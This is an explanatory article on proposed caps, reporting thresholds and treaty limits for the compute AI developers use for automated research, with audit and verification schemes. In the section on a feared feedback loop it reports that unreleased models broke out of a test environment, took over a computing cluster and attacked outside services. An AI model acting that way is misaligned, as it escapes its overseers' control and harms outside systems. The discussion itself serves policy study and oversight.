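# Caps and reporting thresholds on the computing power AI developers use for automated research

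## What research inference is and why some want it limited

A cap on research compute is a proposed rule that would limit how much computing power an AI developer may use to build better models, and especially to run its existing models as researchers. A reporting threshold, a milder rule, would require the developer to tell a regulator or the public when it uses more than a set amount. Both ideas drew attention in 2026, as companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic used their own models for a growing share of their research.

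Developers train a model by running text and practice problems through it on chips and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Both a chatbot's answer to a customer and a research agent's work are inference. A research agent is a model that runs in a loop with software tools, reading a task, writing code, launching an experiment, reading the result and picking the next step, sometimes for hours. Research inference is inference that a developer runs for its own AI research, while external inference serves customers outside the company.

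AI developers use research compute to run agents, to test ideas in experiments, and to carry out the final training runs that produce the models they release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of chips, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data generation and other research. Existing legal thresholds mostly count the compute used to train a single model, so most of this spending falls outside them.

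### How developers divide their chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers publish regular, audited accounts of where their compute goes. It includes a hypothetical example, which is the clearest picture of how a developer might use its whole fleet, meaning all the AI chips it owns or rents. Larsen and Dean both work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

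| Use | Share of fleet | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | External inference |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Models that check for misuse |
| Capability research | 64% | Experiments, data generation, training and agents that serve to make models more capable |
| Other research | 4% | Research with minimal effect on capabilities, such as some safety work |
| Idle | 7% | Spare chips, downtime, new racks not yet in use |

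The missing 2% is customer inference whose output the company later trains on. Larsen and Dean count it toward capabilities, which brings the capability total to 66%.

The proposal's example disclosure has no separate row for research inference. The proposal defines a category of internal inference, which includes evaluations, coding agents and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but the example splits that category between the two research rows. Readers of such a disclosure would learn how much compute went to capability research but not how much of it ran agents.

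Estimates for real companies are coarser. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which measures computing capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the capacity each company had access to at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab about 1 million and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference for its products, whereas research had taken the larger share the year before.

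Anthropic's spending leans further towards research. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. The company's filing for its stock market listing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Shares of spending may not match shares of chips, but the invented disclosure, with 19% for customers, still looks somewhat more research-heavy than either company.

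None of these figures covers the agents alone, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closest. By mid-August 2026, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day worked by the company's research staff. Before June, the agents' total running time was still less than the staff's total working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

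For illustration, if 1,000 researchers averaged $7,000 a day at customer prices, their use would come to about $2.6 billion a year, or 5% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend on compute in 2026. The headcount and the average are both guesses, and the share of actual cost would be lower because customer prices include a profit margin. On these numbers, research inference was a small share of OpenAI's compute in August. But at the growth rate Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, it would not stay small for long, since four more doublings would raise it from 5% to 80%. Either the growth will slow or agents will begin to displace other uses of the chips.

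### From chips to researchers

A little arithmetic turns compute into research labour. Producing one token takes about two operations (FLOP) for each parameter the model uses, a multiplication and an addition. Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and those are the active ones. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Assume that an H100 delivers 2 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Then:

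- 2 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 2 × 10¹¹ = 1,000 tokens per second from one chip
- 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 agents on that chip, if each writes 50 tokens per second

At that rate, 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 (about 17,400 H100-equivalents) would run about 350,000 agents at once. Each agent runs around the clock, the equivalent of three eight-hour workdays every day.

The assumed speed of 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second is already cautious. It is about a tenth of the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses to define the H100-equivalent. A chip generating tokens runs below its peak because its arithmetic units are idle for much of the time while it fetches parameters from memory.

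Even so, the conversion rate of 20 agents per chip seems far too high. OpenAI's numbers allow a rough check. The 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher are about 25 agent-hours, or 1.25 chip-hours at that rate. At $2 an hour, close to what Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid in 2024, the day's agents would cost $2.50. The median researcher's bill is more than $600, over 200 times as much. Some of that gap is profit margin. The rest probably reflects models larger than the one assumed, chips that deliver less than a tenth of their peak performance, and the computing agents use to repeatedly reread long files and their own earlier steps, which the conversion omits because it counts only what they write.

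So the figure of 20 agents per chip could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Even if the true number is a hundred times lower, 1% of OpenAI's fleet could run 3,500 agents, the equivalent of more than 10,000 workdays every day. The number of agents per chip also changes over time. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of compute could run almost 1.8 times as many agents at the end of the year as at the start.

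An agent's workday is also not equivalent to a researcher's. Over the six months before OpenAI published its figures, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

### The feared feedback loop

People who want caps worry about a feedback loop. Developers use compute to run research agents, which find better training methods and write faster code. The next model is then better at research or needs less compute to run, so the same chips can run more or better agents to develop the model after it. If each cycle takes less time than the last, progress speeds up even if no one buys more chips. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, and its extreme form an intelligence explosion.

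AI companies are trying to automate the research that improves AI. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as having begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing as making "closing the loop" the core of its business plan.

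Whether the loop runs away depends on what else research needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, labour means humans and agents together, and compute means the chips that test their ideas. With the same chips, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times as fast, because ideas accumulate faster than anyone can test them. These figures depend on the exponents chosen for the model, but the bottleneck is plausible. OpenAI also calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

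METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and that AI's share drops below half once those chips are counted. If so, Tadepalli concludes, agents alone speed up research less than their numbers suggest, and a limit on research compute would have a larger effect than one might expect.

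Coordination is a second constraint. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of virtual researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, disputes this in a report summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). He argues that limits on how far a team can divide research into parallel pieces and recombine the results could delay or prevent runaway progress.

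The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found the trend towards automated research well supported, but its effect on the pace of AI less clear. Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend line, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August.

IFP says a real speed-up could bring dangers sooner and leave people overseeing less of the work. Its example of the first is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that brought a marked jump in hacking ability. If jumps of that size came every week, defenders could not keep up. Its example of the second is from July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. IFP also raises the possibility that one company could gain undue power by pulling far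 ahead with models nobody outside could use. It calls all of these harms plausible and hard to evaluate, which seems fair because they mostly depend on an acceleration nobody has yet clearly measured.

### The July 2026 letter and the case against hurry

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the count later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories write that the companies think they could be close to automating AI research and that nobody can predict how much this will speed up progress. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical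 and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter asks for a way to slow AI development, but the signatories didn't specify when to use it. IFP complains that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that its request could cover many different policies. About a week after the letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing as moderating when developers reach a given level of capability. It set out several ways to do this, some of which restrict research compute.

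Larsen and Dean argue that to slow AI, a policy must either cut an input to research (computing power, or human or automated labour) or make developers use those inputs less efficiently. Research agents turn computing power into labour, so a limit on chips can restrict both experiments and automated researchers. Chips are also easier to count than ideas. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay AI development by about a year.

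IFP would hold pacing in reserve. It wants analysts to specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. Policy would push compute towards customers, new applications or safety work only past that threshold. IFP is cautious about pacing because delaying advanced AI could also harm people by holding back growth and new medicines.

Another objection is that the pace of AI's effects outside the laboratory will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026).

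Their argument is strongest for the economy at large, where institutions such as hospitals and courts have to change their habits before a better model makes much difference. It is weaker inside an AI company, which can put a new model to work on its own research at once. A model that escapes or helps an attacker also doesn't need an institution to adopt it first. A doubt that does apply to AI companies' own research comes from IFP, which concedes that gains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, may not carry over to open-ended ones. An agent can test whether its code runs faster, but it has no such test for whether a line of research deserves six months of chips. OpenAI reports that high-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of what its research agents write.

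## What draft treaties say about computing power and research

A limit in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, so several groups have drafted agreements for many governments to sign. Nearly all the numbers in these texts apply to training. Reading papers and writing code don't count as training, because a research agent's parameters stay the same while it works. The experiments it launches often do train small models, which would count separately. Whether a company could run a million such agents therefore depends on clauses that the drafters mostly wrote for other purposes.

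### The MIRI draft

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

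Article IV limits training by the total number of operations in a run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and give inspectors its code and access to its data. Inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the site, must approve in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list.
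- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, governments prohibit training.
- For further training of an existing model, known as post-training, the prohibition starts at 10²³ FLOP.

The lower limit on post-training addresses models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues think that stopping people from using those is infeasible, so they try to prevent large modifications instead.

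The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. The inference used for a model's practice attempts during training would therefore probably count towards a run's total, but a research agent's ordinary work would not.

A slightly different version of the treaty is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article IV of that version, an international agency reviews training runs in the middle band, and a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond or ask for more time within 30 days. An overloaded regulator would therefore let training through under this version but block it under the other.

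Article V also requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. This limit makes it impractical for the owner of a small unmonitored cluster to reach the prohibited level of training. Sixteen H100s at half their 8-bit peak perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴.

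Training limits alone would not stop capabilities from advancing, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level has fallen threefold a year. Article VIII therefore restricts research by subject. It covers training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose models or sharply cut the compute needed to build them. It also covers better AI chips, ways of making them, and methods for training across scattered sites. A technical body sorts this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent. Research on applications such as drug discovery stays legal if it doesn't advance general capabilities.

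The website's *Article VIII* is broader because it also restricts improvements to the efficiency of AI "deployment, or use", which would include much of the work that makes inference cheaper. But it applies to "methods used to create frontier models", and under *Article II* that phrase does not cover anything that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. So a company could apparently keep improving the instructions it gives its research agents.

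Article VIII in effect bans some research, however little inference it uses, and sets no limit on inference for the rest. A single agent looking for a better training algorithm could break the rule within hours, while 100,000 agents working on new drugs would not.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the agents are doing, but Article IX relies almost entirely on monitoring people. Inspectors could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track where those researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. *Article IX* on the website lists much the same measures, and neither version includes any accounting of compute. Monitoring people is plausible for human research because there are few researchers to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical.

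AI agents have no employment record to track. This gap may be tolerable for now because people still do nearly all the high-level planning at OpenAI, and interviewers could question whoever gives the agents their tasks. The problem gets worse as agents take over the planning and fewer people need to know what a project is for. An embedded auditor with access to the agents' logs would be more useful than an interviewer, but the draft doesn't require companies to keep such logs.

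### Inference on existing models under the MIRI draft

Article VII would let companies keep running existing models under supervision. Scher and colleagues give running the then-current version of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use. Inspectors would check how declared facilities use their chips, by methods ranging from cameras to rerunning reported workloads.

The technical body may also limit how many operations per second a chip performs. The stated purpose is to help inspectors distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training or other prohibited work, though the limit resembles a cap on inference. The article doesn't specify a number. It also requires operators to switch chips off if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how the chips are used. Since banned research is a prohibited activity, the technical body could presumably use either power against research agents.

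Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. They thought this difficulty was manageable because, as of August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing models could advance superintelligence by much. A year later, OpenAI's agents were working more hours than its research staff, so that assumption is now harder to make.

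Article XIII would act earlier in the process by letting the technical body test models that developers train within the limits. The commentary suggests that reviewers also examine training data for signs that a developer is preparing a model to automate AI research. These checks would not affect models that can already do such research.

### The Miotti and Wasil treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents an earlier treaty, drafted by Miotti and Akash Wasil, that is much stricter on existing models. Its Article II sets a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, both measured by the compute used to develop a system. Governments must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the Moratorium Threshold.

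The MIRI draft would let people keep running DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but this treaty would make it illegal to keep a copy. Research agents built on today's leading models would be illegal for the same reason, however few a company ran. Of the texts considered here, this treaty would probably do the most to stop research inference, though it never mentions the practice.

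Between the two thresholds, developers and users must show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The treaty does not limit how much a model can be run, so a company could run a million copies of a model trained on 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Article II also bans the development and use of human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute went into them. This clause would forbid research agents that reached human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The treaty has no test for deciding when an agent has reached that level, and an agent could be excellent at AI research while falling short of human level elsewhere.

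The treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers do most of their training in shorter number formats, so governments would need a conversion rule. The MIRI draft has one, based on 16-bit operations. Governments can revise the thresholds under both texts.

### Aguirre's limit on speed

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes to limit inference directly. He would set hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation that goes into any model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the rate at which a system may run. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, providing good-faith quarterly estimates at first and cryptographic proof later.

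Chips could enforce part of this. Aguirre describes hardware that stops after a licensed amount of inference until it receives new permission, and hardware that can connect only to approved chips, which would limit the size of a cluster.

Speed limits are meant to prevent loss of control. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster, and doubts that the reader could keep up. A speed limit is a natural response to one enormous system that thinks too fast to supervise, but less obviously a response to many ordinary agents that each work at a modest speed.

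The proposal does not rely on compute alone, which Aguirre calls a blunt proxy for capability. Aguirre also wants developers to face strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. A footnote adds that it would be wise to forbid systems that can autonomously improve themselves. This is the closest the proposal comes to addressing automated research, and the footnote gives no numerical limit.

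### The eight proposals compared

In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four give thresholds, while the other four concentrate on verification and don't specify a number.

The column headings in the comparison are authors' surnames, and none of the eight columns covers the 2023 treaty. "Miotti" refers to *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues whose training limit is a thousand times higher than that treaty's. "Wasil" is a 2024 paper on verification methods. Scher has two columns, one for the MIRI draft and one for a catalogue of verification mechanisms written with Lisa Thiergart. The other four columns cover Aguirre's proposal, a verification paper by Harack and colleagues, another by Baker and colleagues, and *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

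The table below adds the 2023 treaty to the four proposals with thresholds.

| Text | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Speed prohibited above (FLOP/s) | Speed regulated above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (post-training 10²³) | 10²² | none | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
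| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

None of these thresholds caps research inference. The two speed limits come closest, but neither is specific to research. None of the texts has anything like the 15% cap whose effect Larsen and Dean estimated.

### What a speed ceiling would do to research agents

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its 16-bit peak. A ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is therefore roughly 100,000 H100s, and a ceiling of 10¹⁹ is roughly 10,000. The earlier conversion gave 20 agents per chip and might be too high by a factor of a hundred, so the number of agents has a wide range:

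| Ceiling | H100s | Agents at 20 per chip | Agents at one per five chips | Share of OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 2 million | 20,000 | 6% |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 0.6% |

Even the higher ceiling would be severe if it applied to everything a company ran. OpenAI would have to do all its inference, including for customers, on the equivalent of 6% of the chips it had a year ago.

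The wording also matters because a regulator might count only the operations that chips actually perform, whereas these figures count the chips' peak speed. Under the assumptions behind the figure of 20 agents per chip, one agent needs 10¹³ operations per second. If only performed operations counted, a ceiling of 10²⁰ would permit ten million agents instead of two million.

The definition of one system could matter more than whether the exponent is 19 or 20. Aguirre applies the limit to each AI system, which can consist of connected neural networks and other software, not to everything a developer runs. If every agent is a separate system, each one uses a ten-millionth of the limit, and a company can run as many as it has chips for. If agents that share files and divide up a project form one system, the limit might constrain them. A company could then split its agents into teams that exchange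 results only through a human manager or a shared code library. Regulators would need a rule for when agents count as connected.

### The case for permitting inference at first

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why the drafters left inference mostly unrestricted. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, published the paper in August 2026 to examine how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. The plan it describes would prohibit training above a threshold but permit inference on existing models, on the grounds that those models are not yet "catastrophically dangerous". People would keep the services they rely on, which would make restraint less disruptive and easier to defend politically.

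Training is also easier to regulate than running a model. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to worry about every small cluster that could hold a copy. The developer could promise to delete the model, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that all the copies are gone. Training leaves copies across many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

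Barnett concludes that governments should stop before anyone trains such a model. If someone does, governments should at least monitor the developer's inference and watch for theft of the weights. Inspectors could look for prohibited workloads, including AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. They would also have to supervise much smaller clusters.

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s, for example, would make a prohibited training run take two years, but it would not stop someone from running a finished model today. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, which is just enough for a model of one terabyte. At the conversion rates above, such a cluster might run anywhere from 3 to 320 agents.

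The argument is weakest on when permission ends. Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly enough to include a model that can substantially help to develop a harmful successor, or that someone could modify to do so. Depending on how one reads "substantially", models that already carry out research tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic might qualify. The paper concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system has reached that point, and recommends acting early for that reason. But the same caution applies to inference. A government that can't tell whether today's research agents meet that definition has a good reason to monitor them now, starting with the developers, who run new models first.

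Barnett asks governments to prepare and recommends that developers report their models' capabilities and chip stocks, with particular attention to the automation of AI research. He doesn't ask developers to report how much inference they use for that research.

### The bargain between governments

Under all these drafts, governments give up some AI development in return for assurance that their rivals will do the same. The MIRI draft describes this bargain in the most detail. Members keep their chips and existing services but accept inspections, and deny chips to countries that don't join.

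An American official might object that the United States would be giving up its lead. Scher and colleagues concede this, but they argue that superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone, and that the lead is short anyway, since a Chinese company might catch up about six months after a unilateral American pause. Their argument works for readers who agree that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies drastic measures, but an official who thinks the chance is negligible will see the United States giving up a lot for little in return.

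Cheating is a harder problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of extinction. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A data centre of 1,000 has cooling that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They also report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Further work could probably trace most of the rest, but they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. They can't rule out that a state could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it actively tried to.

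Ten thousand hidden H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. They could also run between 2,000 and 200,000 research agents for as long as the site stayed secret.

Scher and colleagues would rely on sources other than satellites. Their draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice. Barnett adds that few people can advance the frontier of AI, so recruiting them for a secret programme might reveal it. This argument is good for human researchers but weaker for AI agents, because a state could copy them into a hidden facility without hiring anyone.

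The draft requires consensus on the Executive Council before a suspected site can be inspected. The Council's first two members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. Each country would still gather its own intelligence, and a refusal would presumably raise suspicion. The draft also authorises sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centres may not be believed, and acting on it could start the war the agreement should help to avoid. Barnett points to a more encouraging precedent in the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

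A country might also wait and then leave the treaty. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and the removal or destruction of the departing country's large clusters, but a government determined to race could ignore both requirements. Scher and colleagues accept this risk in order to keep AI services available, and mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. A country that abandoned the limits would need time to train a larger model, but it could start using existing models for banned research the same day, because they would already be running on its chips.

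Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign such a treaty, and they outline a gradual route. In its second stage, the two countries would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, its capabilities and the hardware that runs it. Scher and colleagues don't mention research agents, but the reports could also cover the chips that run them, well before either country had to accept a ban.

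## What a limit would count and how it would be audited

To enforce a training threshold, an inspector mostly needs to add up the operations in a training run. A limit on research is harder to enforce because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and test a new training method in the afternoon. Someone has to record what the chips did, decide how much of it was research, and convince outsiders that no chips are missing from the record.

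In November 2026, Larsen and Dean published a detailed procedure for the audited accounts they propose, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. They released it quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they say they have little confidence in any single detail.

### One agent's work in the logs

The developer first builds a database that accounts for all its compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. It records each workload as one of four types: R&D, external inference, internal inference (the company's own use of its models) or monitoring (models that check other workloads).

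Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether a small model learns faster when its training data is reordered. The agent reads old results, writes the code and launches a training experiment on a separate group of newer chips. Larsen and Dean propose the fields below, which are filled in here with invented numbers.

| Field | The agent's entry | The experiment's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Internal inference | R&D |
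| User | The access key the agent runs under | The researcher who owns the job |
| Chips | 20 hours on H100s | 1,600 hours on newer chips |
| Model | The model behind the agent | – |
| Data | 30 million tokens | Code and datasets |
| Transcript | Yes | – |
| Feeds into training? | No | – |
| Pointers | To the experiment it launched | Back to the agent, and on to anything the experiment starts |

A pointer refers to another entry and adds no GPU-hours. The company counts the agent's 20 hours and the experiment's 1,600 hours once each, however many pointers connect them. If the experiment starts its own agents, perhaps to analyse its results, each of those gets an entry too.

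Pointers let an auditor go from an experiment to the agent's transcript, see what the experiment was for, and give both the same label. Without them, the auditor would find an agent that wrote some code and, separately, a training job of unclear purpose.

A link can still go missing, for instance if the agent gives its code to a researcher who launches the job manually. Both entries stay in the database, so the total for all research doesn't change. But an estimate of how much research the agents led to would be too low.

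### From chip-hours to a published share

A newer chip does more computation in an hour than an H100, so the company converts all chip-hours to H100-equivalent hours. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the experiment used 4,000 H100-equivalent hours and the whole project used 4,020.

The ratio used to convert newer chips into H100-equivalents affects the share of computing power counted as research. Suppose a company has 500,000 H100s and 200,000 newer chips, and half of the newer ones do capability research. At a ratio of 2.5, research uses 250,000 of 1 million H100-equivalents, or 25%. At a ratio of 2, it uses 200,000 of 900,000, or 22%. Either ratio could be right, since a new chip may be much better at one kind of work than at another. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their ratios so outsiders can at least redo the calculation.

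AI models and people then classify the workloads together. Under this scheme, capability research is any use of compute that improves capabilities, even if it also serves safety, so both the agent and its experiment qualify.

Any chip time missing from the log should be idle time. A fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents has 336 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If the log entries add up to 312 million, the other 24 million, about 7%, are either idle time or work that nobody logged. The company would need some evidence that the chips were idle for those hours, such as records of their electricity use. A company could hide a lot of work by reporting it as idle time, since 7% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

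The company publishes its percentages, perhaps every two weeks. It also has to describe its method, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate its own error rate. It then describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects it did not count as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

Thirty draws are enough to expose large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled category actually went to capability research, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance is 55%, but a year of fortnightly reports would produce 780 draws, which would almost certainly catch even this smaller amount. These figures assume that a reader can recognise capability research from a description the company wrote, which is doubtful.

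Larsen and Dean want the report to go through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires from large developers, and move to financial filings or a dedicated law as soon as possible. Using financial filings is plausible, since Downing reported that Anthropic's stock market filing already splits its compute bill between research and customers. Liability might also lead companies to produce more accurate figures, because a chief executive who answers for them will want to know that they are right.

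### Agents alone or all research

A limit on research inference alone would count only 20 of the 4,020 hours in the example, or about 0.5%, while a limit on all capability research would count all 4,020.

The narrow version suits people who worry mainly about the feedback loop, because it limits agents but leaves human researchers free to run experiments. IFP leans toward this version, since it wants thresholds for specified kinds of automated research.

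But a company could satisfy a narrow limit without slowing down much. It could use the chips it saved for larger experiments, or have its agents think less and launch more trial runs, which would replace inference that counts toward the limit with training that doesn't. The rule would also need to define an agent. Models that help with research range from those that complete a line of code while a person types to those that work alone overnight, with many tools in between.

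A broad limit prevents this kind of substitution because agents and experiments draw on the same allowance. Larsen and Dean propose this version. It restricts people who use no agents, which is a drawback if automation is the only concern. It also requires a judgement about whether each project makes models more capable. A narrow limit wouldn't be much simpler to run, because agents also do safety work and help with payroll, so it would require the same judgement.

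The broad total seems clearly better for a cap. The narrow figure is also worth having for a reporting threshold, because it would show how far automation has gone, and a company could take both figures from the same logs. With the pointers, the company could also calculate how much compute went to experiments that agents launched, which may be more informative than either figure. In the example, the agent used 20 hours of chip time itself and decided how to use another 4,000 hours.

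### Hard cases

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose requirements for a definition. Cutting the compute it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies rearrange or relabel their work to escape it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it contributes to that progress.

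A simple definition that counts everything an AI company does meets all these conditions. Westover and Sheffield don't go that far because they want companies to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety. They also value outside access to models, which spreads power and lets the public see what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, but they are willing to ignore activities that use little compute.

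Ignoring small activities looks risky, but the risk is smaller for a cap than for a ban on particular research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Eight chips are a negligible share of a fleet of a million. This is a serious problem for a ban, because nobody knows how to find every cluster that small. It matters less for a cap because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so companies still need big tests to learn which ideas to keep, and those tests show up in the logs.

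Evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, are hard to classify because the same test can have two purposes. A company may test whether a finished model could help someone build a weapon, which mainly serves safety. It may also use a test to rank twenty experimental models and develop the best one, which is capability research. Larsen and Dean divide evaluations according to their effect on capabilities. An auditor would have to find out who used the scores and for what. A strict regulator could count every evaluation whose results reach the people designing the next model, but then a company near its cap could free up computing power by testing less. Exempting tests chosen by outside evaluators would reduce that incentive.

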